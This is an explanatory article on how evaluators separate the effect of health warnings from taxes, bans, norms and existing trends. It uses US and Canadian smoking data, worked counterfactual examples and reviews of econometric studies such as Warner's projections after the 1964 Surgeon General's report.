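# Did the Warning Change Behaviour? Separating the Effects of Risk Communication from Taxes, Bans, Norms and Existing Trends

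## Warnings, falling trends and the problem of attribution

Risk communication is any message meant to tell people about a danger, such as a label on a pack, an official report, an advertisement or a notice on a screen. Governments and companies issue these messages partly to inform people and partly to change their behaviour. Evaluators then try to establish how much of any later change in behaviour the message caused. This is difficult because warnings usually coincide with other influences, such as taxes, bans, changing norms and existing trends. The best-known case is cigarette smoking in the United States, where records go back more than a century.

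*Consumption Data*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows that US cigarette consumption rose from 54 per adult in 1900 to a peak of 4,345 in 1963, then fell to 1,814 by 2004. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) puts it at about 1,200 in 2012. Smoking prevalence, the share of adults who smoke at a given time, also fell. It was 42.4% in 1965, according to *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026), a statement from the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The latest official figure is 9.1% for 2025 (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, 2026). The CDC counts as a current smoker anyone who has smoked at least 100 cigarettes and now smokes every day or some days (Fortune, 2026).

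The 9.1% comes from a sample of more than 24,200 adults, so the CDC reports it with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6% to 9.7%. If the CDC drew many samples in the same way and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true share. This uncertainty matters when interpreting small changes. Norris and colleagues put smoking at 9.4% in the first half of 2025 and 8.8% in the second, a fall of 0.6 percentage points. (A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages; a fall from 20% to 19% is one point, or 5% in relative terms.) If the two halves count as separate samples, the interval for that difference runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 0.5, so these two figures alone cannot settle whether smoking fell during the year. A confidence interval accounts for little beyond chance differences in who was sampled.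 It does not correct for smokers who deny smoking or show why a figure changed.

### What governments did while smoking fell

*Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, lists well over a hundred developments between 1964 and 1988. The main public measures, with the legal settlement that came ten years later, were these:

- 11 January 1964: Surgeon General Luther Terry released his advisory committee's report, which named cigarette smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men. It made front pages across the country the next day, as Brandt (1990), in *The Cigarette, Risk, and American Culture*, recounts.
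- 1964 to 1972: States raised their cigarette taxes in a steady run.
- 1966: A health warning appeared on every cigarette pack, under a law that Congress had passed the year before.
- 1967 to 1970: Stations that broadcast cigarette commercials had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. The Federal Communications Commission imposed this under the Fairness Doctrine, its rule that broadcasters must air opposing views on controversial subjects.
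- January 1971: A federal ban took cigarette advertising off radio and television. The compulsory anti-smoking messages ended with it.
- 1973 to 1975: Arizona restricted smoking in a number of public places, Connecticut passed the first state law covering restaurants, and Minnesota adopted a comprehensive clean indoor air law. A federal ban on smoking on short domestic flights took effect in 1988.
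- 1 January 1983: The federal tax doubled from 8 to 16 cents a pack, its first rise since 1951.
- 1998: Tobacco companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboard advertising.

Popular accounts tend to credit the decline in smoking to many causes at once. Fortune lists taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and the falling acceptability of smoking in public, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The U.S. Surgeon General's 2014 report acknowledges that it is "difficult to measure" how far particular interventions after 1964 influenced tobacco use.

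Timing alone cannot show that a warning reduced smoking, because during a long decline smoking falls after almost any event. If every state had changed the colour of its cigarette tax stamp in 1980, more than two decades of falling consumption would have followed. Consumption per adult fell in every year from 1981 to 2004 except 2001, when it barely moved.

For the earlier years, timing is misleading in the opposite direction. The CDC figures show that cigarette consumption fell 3.5% in 1964, then rose slightly in 1965 and in 1966, the year the warning reached every pack. Consumption fell in each year from 1967 to 1970 and rose in each of the three years after broadcast cigarette advertising ended. Timing alone would suggest that pack labels did nothing and that the advertising ban made people smoke more.

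### Counterfactual, existing trend, confounder, mediator

The effect of a warning is the difference between what people did and what the same people would have done over the same period without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, called the counterfactual. For the 1964 Surgeon General's report on smoking, it is what Americans would have done if Luther Terry had never held the press conference announcing the findings. Every estimate of the report's effect therefore relies on a substitute for the counterfactual, and much of the disagreement between evaluators is about which substitute is better.

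Evaluators can estimate a warning's effect by extending the trend that preceded it and measuring how far actual behaviour departs from that trend. This method works only if the trend would have continued without the warning.

A confounder is something that affects both whether or when a warning appears and the behaviour being measured. Research on smoking and lung cancer is one example. It accumulated through the 1950s and gave Terry's committee its evidence, but it also reached smokers directly. Consumption per adult fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954, when the findings first received wide publicity, though it was climbing again by 1955. The 1954 fall was larger than the fall in 1964, the year of the report. An evaluator who credits the report with persuading every smoker who responded to the cancer evidence therefore overstates its effect, because some had responded to the earlier research.

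A mediator, by contrast, is a step through which a warning has its effect, such as a changed belief or another policy. According to ABC News' *The rise and fall of America's deadly love affair with the cigarette* (2026), the 1964 report helped lead to pack warnings, bans on cigarette commercials and restrictions on where people could smoke. If so, some of the effect of those measures is also an effect of the report.

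The effects of cigarette taxes can be hard to separate from those of the anti-smoking campaign. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* reviews at length the work of the economist Kenneth Warner, who analysed the taxes in two ways. If state legislators raised taxes because of the health evidence, the higher price was one of the ways the campaign worked. If they only wanted revenue, the price rise was a separate cause that happened to coincide with the campaign. The consumption figures are the same in both cases, so only evidence about the legislators' reasons could distinguish them, and those reasons were probably mixed.

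### Three sources of false attribution

#### A decline already under way

Smoking among American doctors fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% by 1964, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's 2014 report. Among medical students at Johns Hopkins, it averaged 65% from 1948 to 1951 and was below 40% by 1965. Comparing doctors in 1949 with doctors in 1980 would therefore credit the Surgeon General's 1964 report with a decline that was already half complete when it was published.

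The report may still have had some effect beyond the existing trend. In a 1965 survey of doctors in Oregon, 36% said they had changed their tobacco use in response to it. Former smokers who had quit before 1964 more often cited physical symptoms, while those who quit afterwards more often cited the scientific evidence. People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, particularly a year after a famous report has supplied a respectable one, but we would expect this shift if the report had some effect.

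Among the general public, by contrast, consumption per adult was still rising in 1963, so there was no existing national decline that could be mistaken for an effect of the report. The trend before a warning depends on whose behaviour is under study, and it can be falling in one group while rising in another.

#### Other measures beginning at the same time

Between 1964 and 1971, smokers received the Surgeon General's report, pack warnings and broadcast messages while cigarette prices were also rising. Harris (1987), in *The 1983 Increase in the Federal Cigarette Excise Tax*, calculates that the price of a pack rose by about 13 cents in this period and that state and local taxes made up about half of the rise. Without the tax increases, the price after inflation would hardly have changed. Both the health information and the higher taxes reduced consumption, and Harris notes that economists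 have tried repeatedly to separate their effects, especially for the drop of 1967 to 1970. He takes the studies to agree that both mattered, but that agreement does not extend to how much each contributed.

Measures can also coincide and have opposite effects. The 1971 ban removed both cigarette commercials and anti-smoking messages. Hamilton (1972), whose work is summarised in *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, estimated that the commercials had raised annual consumption by 95 cigarettes per adult, while the anti-smoking messages had reduced it by 531. On those estimates, the ban increased smoking because it removed the messages that had the larger effect. Baltagi and Levin (1986) found no evidence that the ban increased smoking, and several other analysts concluded that broadcast bans reduce smoking slightly. A single national series cannot resolve this disagreement because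 it contains no period in which one kind of advertisement stopped and the other continued.

#### Changing attitudes that produce both the warning and the decline

Changing attitudes can lead to laws and warnings. Politicians find it easier to restrict smoking once many voters have quit or come to dislike it, and those voters would probably have gone on smoking less without the restriction. Public opinion on smoking in public places changed before officials acted. In 1970, before any Surgeon General had spoken about harm to non-smokers, 58% of men and 72% of women who had never smoked agreed that smoking should be allowed in fewer public places.

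Warner (1981) found that an index of state laws restricting smoking closely tracked the fall in consumption after 1973, but he declined to read this as cause and effect. He thought both probably reflected "a prevailing nonsmoking ethos". Chaloupka and Saffer (1988) suggested that the influence ran mainly the other way, with low demand for cigarettes making a clean-air law more likely to pass. Lewit (1988) found less smoking where strict laws were in force but could not determine whether the laws or the decline had come first. A correlation between laws and smoking would therefore appear whether or not the laws worked.

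Attitudes are harder to classify as a mediator or a confounder for the 1964 report itself. Brandt notes that most Americans already associated cigarettes with cancer when it came out, which suggests that it arrived late in a change of opinion. But many were still unconvinced two years later. In a 1966 poll, only 40% of respondents called smoking a major cause of lung cancer, 27% called it a minor cause, and the remaining third were unsure. The report and its successors may therefore have changed some people's beliefs. If so, the non-smoking ethos of the 1970s was a mediator of the 1964 report's effects but a confounder in evaluations of the 1975 indoor-smoking laws.

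### A worked example

In an invented country, 40% of adults smoke. Over five years the share falls to 37%. The government then puts a warning on every pack, and over the next five years the share falls to 34%.

A before-and-after comparison subtracts 34 from 37 and credits the warning with 3 percentage points. An evaluator who continues the old trend reasons differently. Smoking had been falling by 0.6 points a year, five more years at that rate would have taken it from 37% to 34%, and 34% is where it ended up, so the warning gets no credit. Both calculations are correct. They differ in what they assume would have happened without the warning, and other assumptions are possible:

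| Assumed course without the warning | Expected prevalence after five years | Reduction credited to the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking stays where it was | 37% | 3 points |
| The decline continues at half its old speed | 35.5% | 1.5 points |
| Smoking falls by the same proportion as before (7.5%) | 34.2% | 0.2 points |
| Smoking falls by the same number of points as before | 34% | None |
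| The decline speeds up for some other reason | 33% | Minus 1 point: the warning did harm |

The observed figures are the same in every row. A survey ten times as large would narrow the confidence interval around the 34% but would not show which row is right. Choosing between the rows requires outside information, such as why smoking was falling before the warning, whether a tax rose in the same year, or what happened in a similar country that issued no warning. Assuming that the earlier trend would have continued is usually better than assuming that smoking would have stayed level, but it is still a guess. The people who find it easiest to quit may already have done so. In that case, the decline would have slowed without the warning, and the warning would deserve some credit.

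When a behaviour is rising, as the use of AI now is, a warning that works can look like a failure. If smoking in the invented country had been climbing by 3 points every five years, a warning that held it at 37% would have prevented a 3-point rise, but a before-and-after comparison would have shown no effect. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* sets out the argument of Warner and Murt (1982), who believed that this had happened with American women. They argued that women's smoking, which stayed roughly level from 1964 to the late 1970s, would otherwise have kept rising as men's had two or three decades earlier.

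## Deciding which effect to estimate and which outcome to measure

Two evaluators can study the same warning without making mistakes and still reach different answers because they interpret "did the warning work?" differently. A careful study therefore begins by defining its estimand, the exact effect it aims to estimate, including for whom, compared with what, and over what period.

It is easy to overlook what a warning is being compared with. *Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure* (Chipty, 2016) recounts that the picture warnings Australia put on cigarette packs in March 2006 replaced smaller text warnings dating from 1995. A study of that change can estimate how much the pictures added to the effect of the text, but not how many more Australians would have smoked if packs had never carried a warning. The added effect could be small even if warnings as a whole had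 greatly reduced smoking.

New and existing users may also respond differently to a warning. A smoker of twenty years has to overcome an addiction to act on it, while a 15-year-old who has never smoked only has to refuse a cigarette. Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981), reviewed in *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, estimated that the anti-smoking messages on American television and radio cut teenage smoking by 5.2% in their first year. By the second year, the messages had lost their novelty and some of their effect. National sales figures could not have shown these changes in teenage smoking because they do not record buyers' ages.

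The answer also depends on how long the evaluator waits. In most studies of single events, such as the 1964 Surgeon General's report, the estimated fall in cigarette consumption was 3% to 8% in the year of the event. Many analysts concluded that consumption soon returned to its earlier course, while others believed that some events had lowered it permanently. A twelve-month study would have found the same fall whether it was temporary or permanent. Other effects take decades to appear, because a teenager who never starts smoking would otherwise have bought cigarettes for much of a lifetime.

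A complete estimand for picture warnings might be the difference, three years after pictures replaced text, between the share of people aged 15 to 24 who smoke daily and the share who would have smoked daily if the text warnings had stayed. If the new warnings also helped bring about a tax rise, the evaluator still has to decide whether to count the tax rise's effects.

### When a tax is part of the warning's effect

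The total effect of a warning includes everything the warning causes, while the direct effect excludes anything that happens through a specified mediator, such as a tax that the warning made politically possible.

Suppose a warning persuades smokers to buy 2% fewer cigarettes. It also persuades legislators to raise the cigarette tax, and the higher price cuts purchases by another 4%. The warning's total effect is a fall of about 6%, but an evaluator who controls for price will find only the direct effect of 2%. That estimate is correct for the message's effect on smokers at a given price, but it excludes about two-thirds of the total effect.

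If the legislature would have passed the same tax anyway, the warning caused only the 2% fall, and an evaluator who fails to control for price will estimate its effect at three times its true size. Intermediate cases are also possible, because a warning may make a tax larger than it would have been.

| Tax rise without the warning | True total effect of the warning | Estimate if the evaluator ignores price | Estimate if the evaluator controls for price |
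| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Half as large | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| The same | 2% | 6% | 2% |

Neither method gives the total effect in every row, so the choice between them again depends on why the tax rose.

The Surgeon General's 1989 report, following Warner, treated taxation as "both a component of the campaign and an independent phenomenon". Warner projected that, without the campaign, consumption per adult in 1987 would have been 79% above its actual level if prices had followed the same course anyway, and 89% above it if the campaign was responsible for the price changes after 1963. The assumption about taxes therefore changes his estimate fairly little, though both figures depend on the rest of the projection.

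Some evidence suggests that health concerns did influence legislators. From 1921 to 1952, tobacco-growing states taxed cigarettes much as other states did. As the public learned of the link with illness, the other states became much more likely to raise their taxes, according to work by Warner cited in *Youth Smoking, Cigarette Prices, and Anti-Smoking Sentiment* (DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues, 2006). Inflation-adjusted cigarette prices rose every year from 1964 to 1972, then fell until 1981. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* links the fall to fears of smuggling from low-tax states, so a pause in tax rises need not mean that legislators had lost interest in health. But this evidence concerns the health case against smoking in general, so it cannot establish that a particular warning, rather than the research behind it, led to a particular tax.

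Other tax rises had little to do with health. Singleton (2008), in *Public Sentiment and Tobacco Control Policy*, studied the rises of 1995 to 2001 and left out the next two years, when 25 states raised cigarette taxes, largely because of budget deficits. An evaluator of a warning issued in 2000 would have good reason to treat a tax raised to reduce a deficit as a separate cause and control for it.

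Controlling for price also requires an estimate of how strongly smokers respond to it. Economists express this as a price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought for a 1% change in price. If the tax in the invented example raised the price by 10%, an elasticity of −0.4 would attribute a 4% fall in purchases to the tax and leave 2% for the warning and anything else that changed. If the true elasticity is −0.2, the tax accounts for only 2%, which leaves 4%. Overestimating the response to price therefore makes a warning look less effective than it was.

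### Anti-smoking sentiment as a common cause

Economists have often estimated how much smoking responds to price by comparing states with high and low cigarette taxes. DeCicca and colleagues argued that this comparison exaggerates the response, because anti-smoking sentiment can reduce smoking and also lead states to set high taxes, just as it can lead them to restrict smoking.

To test this, they built a measure of anti-smoking sentiment for each state from 616,796 responses to a Census Bureau survey, collected in three rounds between 1992 and 1999. They used nine questions, including whether restaurants and bars should allow smoking, whether tobacco companies should be free to advertise, and whether anyone could smoke in the respondent's home. People who gave an anti-smoking answer to one question tended to do so on the others. The team combined the nine answers into one score using factor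 analysis, a technique for estimating a single quantity behind correlated answers. Kentucky, a tobacco-growing state, had the lowest score in every round and Utah the highest.

They then added the score to models of smoking among people a national education study had followed since 1988, when they were in eighth grade. The 1992 sample had 16,730 people, most of them about 18, and the 2000 sample had 11,490, most of them about 26. The elasticities below cover two decisions, whether to smoke and how many cigarettes to smoke a day.

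| Price elasticity | Without the sentiment score | With the sentiment score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a person smokes, 1992 | −0.763 | +0.082 |
| Whether a person smokes, 2000 | −0.586 | −0.111 |
| How much smokers smoke, 1992 | −0.302 | +0.022 |
| How much smokers smoke, 2000 | −0.658 | −0.518 |

A 10% higher price was associated with about 6% to 8% fewer young smokers before adjusting for the score, but afterwards the association was close to zero and no longer statistically significant. Price was still associated with how much smokers in 2000 smoked.

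Price may still affect whether young people smoke. The standard errors imply that the adjusted figure for 2000 is compatible with any elasticity from roughly −0.5 to +0.3, and the lower end is close to the unadjusted estimate. The effect of sentiment itself is also uncertain. The model predicts that a shift from California's level of anti-smoking sentiment to Kentucky's would raise smoking by about 12 percentage points, but DeCicca and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. States with strong anti-smoking sentiment may also run tobacco-control programmes, which the model omits.

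Sentiment could also mediate the tax's effect. If a higher price leads adults to quit, and people who have quit become less tolerant of smoking, then controlling for sentiment removes part of the tax's effect. The team rebuilt the score using only households in which nobody had ever smoked, and the main results did not change. They also found that a state's sentiment in 1992 predicted how its taxes changed by 2000, but its taxes in 1992 did not predict how its sentiment changed. Both checks suggest that sentiment mostly came first.

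In the main reply, *Cigarette Taxes and Youth Smoking*, Carpenter and Cook (2007) used surveys of high school students from 1991 to 2005. They confirmed that the link between taxes and youth smoking shrinks once the model includes sentiment, but in their data it remained negative and statistically significant. Their preferred method compares each state with itself as its tax changes and removes year-to-year changes common to all states. This eliminates constant differences between states, including constant differences in sentiment. With this method, they estimated that a tax rise of one dollar a pack cut the share of students who smoked by 3 to 6 percentage points, an elasticity of −0.23 to −0.56.

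That method has a weakness if sentiment changes at different speeds in different states. DeCicca and colleagues found that in the early 1990s, it tended to rise faster in states where it was already above average. Carpenter and Cook answer that adding the sentiment score to their preferred models did not change their conclusions. The two teams also studied different age groups, high school students and the 26-year-olds in the 2000 sample, so both could be right about their own group.

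Later work has not settled the matter. *Cigarette Taxes and Youth Smoking: Updated Estimates* (Hansen, Sabia and Rees, 2015) added four more rounds of the same student surveys and found little sign of a tax effect between 2007 and 2013. Rees adds that the effect disappears for the whole period from 1991 to 2013 if the model gives each state its own straight-line trend. Such trends can absorb a gradual effect of the taxes as well as a gradual change in sentiment. Singleton used a different indicator of sentiment, the share of adults who smoked, broken down by education and by whether they planned to quit. States with many college-educated smokers who had no plans to quit raised their taxes less. Controlling for these shares reduced the elasticity of cigarette sales from −2.0 to −1.27. By contrast, Ohsfeldt, Boyle and Capilouto (1999) had found a larger elasticity after allowing for the influence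 of sentiment on taxes.

In *Price Isn't Everything*, Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023) examined what else was changing when cigarette taxes rose. They used birth certificates to track smoking among pregnant women before and after 150 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1989 and 2009. Newspapers ran more headlines about cigarettes before a tax change, and states adopted more restrictions on where people could smoke. Anti-smoking funding also tended to rise, but not by a statistically significant amount. Smoking declined gradually, starting well before the new tax took effect, with no clear drop when it did. After they controlled for news coverage, funding, restrictions and the tobacco industry's political donations, the estimated response to the tax fell by 52%, and the elasticity went from −0.566 to −0.286.

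Whether the smaller figure is better depends on which effect is of interest. A proposal to raise a tobacco tax starts a public argument about smoking, and if that argument produced the headlines, they are part of the law's effect. Controlling for them isolates the effect of price. That estimate helps predict the response to a price change alone, but it understates the effect of passing the law.

An evaluator of a warning has the same problem with sentiment, which can be a confounder before the warning appears and a mediator afterwards. When estimating the warning's total effect, it is safer to control only for sentiment measured before the warning began.

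### From noticing a warning to lasting change

For a warning to reduce smoking, people must notice it, believe it, decide to quit, try to quit and succeed. Evaluators can measure any of these stages. The early ones change quickly but are weaker evidence of a health benefit, while the later ones matter more but are harder to attribute to the warning.

**Noticing.** Within weeks of a warning's appearance, surveys can measure how many people have seen it. A high figure shows only that the warning reached people. Comparisons between people who noticed it and people who did not are also hard to interpret, because heavy smokers handle more packs and so have the most chances to see a warning, while smokers already thinking of quitting may pay it more attention.

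**Belief.** In the mid-1960s, many Americans still doubted that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, so a warning could change many minds. By the time picture warnings were introduced, fewer people were left to convince. Irvine and Nguyen (2021) note in *Shock and awe or incentive-compatible harm reduction* that few smokers are now unaware of the harm.

People can also accept a warning and respond in an unintended way. Filtered cigarettes went from 1% of the American market in 1952 to 38% in 1957, after the first wide publicity about cancer. Low-tar brands grew from 4% in 1970 to 56% in 1981, helped by advertising that hinted at health benefits. Many smokers who switched presumably believed that smoking was dangerous, but they kept smoking.

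**Intention.** Smokers can say they plan to quit without doing anything about it, and a recent warning may make that seem the proper answer. Their answers also reflect general attitudes to smoking. In the survey data that Singleton used, 27.3% of smokers who were seriously considering quitting within six months supported a ban on smoking in restaurants, against 12.9% of other smokers. A warning that makes smoking less respectable could therefore increase stated intentions to quit without bringing anyone closer to quitting.

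**Quit attempts.** An attempt is stronger evidence than an intention because it is an action, but most attempts fail. Suppose that 20% of adults smoke, that 40% of smokers try to quit each year, and that one attempt in twenty lasts. If a warning raises the share who try to 44%, attempts rise by a tenth, which a large survey of smokers could detect. Those 4 extra attempts per 100 smokers produce 0.2 extra lasting quitters, which lowers smoking prevalence by 0.04 percentage points. Even that assumes the extra attempts succeed as often as the others.

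Smoking prevalence is closer to what matters for health, but surveys of it depend on people answering honestly. Studies that check answers against chemical traces of tobacco suggest that people report fairly accurately whether they smoke, but understate how much. A campaign that makes smoking embarrassing could lead more smokers to deny it, and surveys would then record a fall in smoking that had not happened.

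Prevalence also responds slowly. Chipty, an economist commissioned by Australia's health department, illustrates this with an imagined policy that affects only people aged 14 to 24. It cuts the share of non-smokers in this group who start each year by a fifth, from 1.0% to 0.8%, and raises the share of smokers who quit by a fifth, from 7.6% to 9.2%. Daily smoking in the whole population then falls by only 0.07 percentage points after one year, 0.13 after two and 0.18 after three.

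The effect is small because few people start or stop in any one year. In a group of 1,000 young people of whom 120 smoke, the policy keeps about two of the 880 non-smokers from starting and leads about two more of the 120 smokers to quit. That makes four fewer smokers per 1,000 young people, and the difference is smaller still when the average includes everyone aged 25 or over, whose behaviour has not changed. A survey the size of the CDC's, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point, would probably fail to detect any of the three falls. An evaluator who expects a warning to work mainly on the young would do better to measure starting and quitting in that age group directly.

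Even large national surveys can disagree about how many people smoke. Canada introduced picture warnings in January 2001. For that year the Canadian Tobacco Use Monitoring Survey put prevalence at 21.7%, while the Canadian Community Health Survey put it at 26.0%. Irvine and Nguyen compare the two over the following years:

| | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | Fall, 2001–2003 | Fall, 2003–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
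| Tobacco survey | 21.7% | 20.9% | 18.7% | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |
| General health survey | 26.0% | 23.1% | 21.8% | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |

If the gap between the surveys were constant, an evaluator could use either one and see the same change. But the gap was 4.3 points in 2001 and averaged 2.9 in the other years for which both surveys have figures. In the tobacco survey, smoking fell from 24.4% in 2000 by 2.7 points in 2001, the year picture warnings were introduced. If the gap in 2001 had been its usual size and the health survey's figure was right, the fall would have been only 1.3 points. Irvine and Nguyen think the health survey may be more reliable because it interviewed about 135,000 people, compared with 20,000 for the tobacco survey, but a larger sample does not correct for differences in how a survey asks its questions or who agrees to answer.

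Sales figures come from manufacturers and tax records, so they do not depend on smokers reporting their smoking honestly. But smokers stock up before a tax rise and buy across state lines after it, so a state's recorded sales can fall when smoking does not. The figures also omit smuggled cigarettes, which made up perhaps a third of the market in some Canadian provinces in the early 1990s. When sales do fall, the figures do not show whether fewer people are smoking or each smoker is smoking fewer cigarettes.

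The unit of measurement matters too. Schneider, Klein and Murphy (1981) estimated that three anti-smoking events together had reduced American cigarette consumption by 8.3% but tobacco consumption by 39%, because smokers had switched to filtered and low-tar brands that contained less tobacco. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* objects that manufacturers were also learning to make cigarettes with less tobacco, by using fillers and reprocessed scraps, and would have done so whatever smokers wanted.

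In Canada, cigarette sales and the tobacco survey suggest different timing for the decline in smoking. Shipments from manufacturers to retailers fell by 1.7% in 2001 and by 14.6% over the next two years. Smoking prevalence in the survey fell by 11% in relative terms in 2001 and by only 4% over the next two years. An evaluator who relied on the survey would place most of the decline in the first year of the picture warnings, while one who relied on shipments would place it later, in a period when the inflation-adjusted price of cigarettes rose by almost 70%.

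## Projecting the old trend forward: smoking after the 1964 Surgeon General's report

The Surgeon General's 1964 report reached the whole United States at once, so evaluators had no group of Americans who had missed it. They used earlier years to build the counterfactual instead. The best-known attempt is by Warner (1977), in *The effects of the anti smoking campaign on cigarette consumption*. He estimated the combined effect of the report and the publicity and policies that followed it, in three steps:

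1. Fit a demand equation to data from before the campaign. Such an equation estimates how many cigarettes people will buy, given influences such as price and income.
2. Run the equation forward past 1964 as if the campaign had never happened.
3. Compare the prediction for each year with actual consumption, and treat the gap as the campaign's effect.

*U.S. Cigarette Smoking and Health Warnings* (Blaine and Reed, 1994) gives a typical demand equation, in which yearly cigarette sales per adult depend on inflation-adjusted price and income, the share of adults aged 35 to 44 (the heaviest-smoking ages), and the market shares of filtered and low-tar cigarettes. Each variable has a coefficient that measures how sales change with it. For example, a rise of one percentage point in the share of adults aged 35 to 44 is associated with 45 to 63 more cigarettes per adult per year. A projection keeps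 the coefficients from before 1964 and inserts the actual prices, incomes and ages of later years. Unlike a straight line drawn through past consumption, it can therefore allow for a tax rise or an ageing population.

Warner found that major events, such as the 1964 report, immediately cut yearly cigarette consumption per person by 4 to 5%, but that these drops soon faded. The cumulative effect was much larger. He estimated that consumption in 1975 would probably have been 20 to 30% higher without the anti-smoking campaign. He considered this estimate conservative because it did not account for smokers who had switched to low-tar brands.

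Short-lived drops could add up to such a large effect because Warner compared consumption with a rising path. *Smoking Scare?* (1965), published in U.S. News & World Report that January, compared sales with their old level and reported that people were smoking about as much as before the report. If consumption would otherwise have grown by 1.5% in 1964, the actual fall of 3.5% put it about 5% below the path. Even if consumption then returned to its 1963 level and stayed there, the gap would widen every year from then on.

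Most of Warner's estimated effect is therefore predicted growth that did not happen. Actual consumption fell by only about 5% between 1963 and 1975, according to the summary of his paper in an undergraduate thesis, *The Influences of Negative Publicity on Cigarette Sales* (Cheever, 2008). If consumption in 1963 is set at 100, it was about 95 in 1975, and Warner estimated that it would have been between 114 and 124 without the campaign. About 5 points of that gap are an observed decline, and the other 14 to 24 are predicted growth, equal to 1.1 to 1.8% a year for twelve years.

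### If growth had been about to slow

The estimate is sensitive to how long that growth would have lasted. The table below assumes growth of 1.5% a year, near the middle of the range that Warner's figures imply, and ends that growth at different dates.

| Assumed course without the campaign | Consumption in 1975 (1963 = 100) | Excess over the actual level of 95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 1.5% a year to 1975 | 120 | 26% |
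| Growth stops after 1970 | 111 | 17% |
| Growth stops after 1967 | 106 | 12% |
| No growth after 1963 | 100 | 5% |
| A fall of 0.5% a year from 1963 | 94 | −1% |

Assuming that growth would have stopped in 1967 more than halves the estimated effect, and assuming a slow decline from 1963 eliminates it. Warner accepted that growth would have ended at some point, but *Lessons for addressing obesity from the history of tobacco control* (Warner, 2004) put the eventual plateau at around 6,000 cigarettes per adult a year, more than 40% above the 1963 peak of about 4,200.

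Men's smoking gives some reason to doubt this. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* reports the highest share of men who ever smoked at one time, by decade of birth:

| Men born | Year their smoking peaked | Share smoking at the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1901–1910 | 1938 | 62% |
| 1911–1920 | 1947 | 71% |
| 1921–1930 | 1953 | 70% |
| 1931–1940 | 1962 | 61% |
| 1941–1950 | 1969 | 58% |
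| 1951–1960 | 1980 | 42% |

The peak smoking rate had stopped rising with men born in the 1910s and 1920s. It was 9 points lower for men born in the 1930s, whose smoking peaked two years before the report. Further growth would have had to come mainly from women or from heavier smoking. Women had room to catch up, because 44% of those born in the 1930s smoked in 1965, compared with 59% of men the same age.

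The peak may have been lower for men born in the 1930s because smoking had already spread to the men likely to take it up. Alternatively, these men may have been responding to the cancer findings of the early 1950s, which became news when many of them were in their teens. In that case, health information had already reduced smoking, and without any such information there would have been even more smokers than Warner projected. The reduction that came before the 1964 report still could not be attributed to it.

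Filters' market share rose from under 3% before 1954 to more than half by 1960, and Blaine and Reed associate each extra percentage point with 8 to 10 more cigarettes per adult per year. On those estimates, the spread of filters added roughly 360 to 480 cigarettes per adult to yearly consumption in the years just before the report. An equation without a filter variable would also project this increase forward as ordinary growth, even though filters' share could not exceed 100%.

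### Fitting one equation to the whole period

Many economists fit one equation to the years on both sides of 1964 instead of projecting the earlier trend forward. They include a variable for the health news, usually set to 1 in the affected years and 0 in the others, and its coefficient is the estimated effect. Warner's later estimates for 1987 also come from an equation of this kind, fitted to data from 1947 to 1987. He included the previous year's consumption as a measure of addiction, so that a drop in one year carried over into the next.

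A variable that switches from 0 to 1 can only represent a response that happens all at once. Gallet and Agarwal (1999), in *The Gradual Response of Cigarette Demand to Health Information*, object that smokers are addicted and need time to believe a new finding and change their habits. They let the coefficients move gradually from old values to new ones and tried every possible pair of start and end years. A shift from 1961 to 1971 fit best. Consumption was still rising in 1961, so their result means that people were buying less than prices, incomes and advertising would have predicted.

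If they are right, an equation fitted to all the years up to 1963 already includes part of the response to health news. They also estimate that the price elasticity of demand went from −2.37 before the shift to −0.14 after it, so a 10% price rise would have cut purchases by about 24% in the earlier period and about 1.4% in the later one. Because prices rose after 1964, a projection that used the earlier elasticity would predict too little smoking and so understate the campaign's effect. But their data begin in 1955, so the earlier elasticity is based on only about six years of data, and it is far larger than most estimates. Blaine and Reed, whose data begin in 1946, put the elasticity between −0.38 and −0.62 for the whole period.

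Blaine and Reed treat the health news as three episodes. The first, in 1954, produced the largest single-year drop, 6 to 8%, and they assume its effect faded afterwards. They model the second as growing in equal steps from 1964 to 1970. The third grows by one unit every year from 1971, and each unit goes with about 90 to 110 fewer cigarettes per adult. They read this as a response to health information and stronger policy. However, a variable that rises by one every year is a straight-line trend, so it would pick up anything that changed steadily after 1971, including the falling acceptability of smoking, whether or not health information was the cause.

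### Broadcast messages that started and then stopped

The anti-smoking messages on American television and radio provide better evidence about the effect of warnings than the report does, because they largely stopped after 1970. Nobody could withdraw the report once it was published, so any later decline in smoking might be its effect or might have happened anyway. If the messages worked, smoking should have fallen when they began and recovered when they stopped, a reversal that a slow change in norms would not produce.

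Consumption fell in all four years of the messages and rose in each of the next three. Warner describes the fall as the first four-year decline since the cigarette appeared.

The recovery in smoking after the messages ended is better evidence that they worked than the decline while they were running. Rising taxes pushed cigarette prices up between 1967 and 1970, so price explains some of the decline. In 1971 and 1972, taxes were still pushing the retail price up faster than inflation, and the warning on packs had become more strongly worded. Both changes should have reduced smoking, yet consumption rose.

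This evidence is still not conclusive, because rising incomes may have contributed to the recovery. Tobacco companies also moved their advertising money into other promotions, such as coupons and shop displays, and by the mid-1970s their inflation-adjusted advertising spending was higher than before the ban. Some smokers who switched to low-tar brands may have smoked more cigarettes to get the same nicotine, although those brands had only 9% of the market in 1974.

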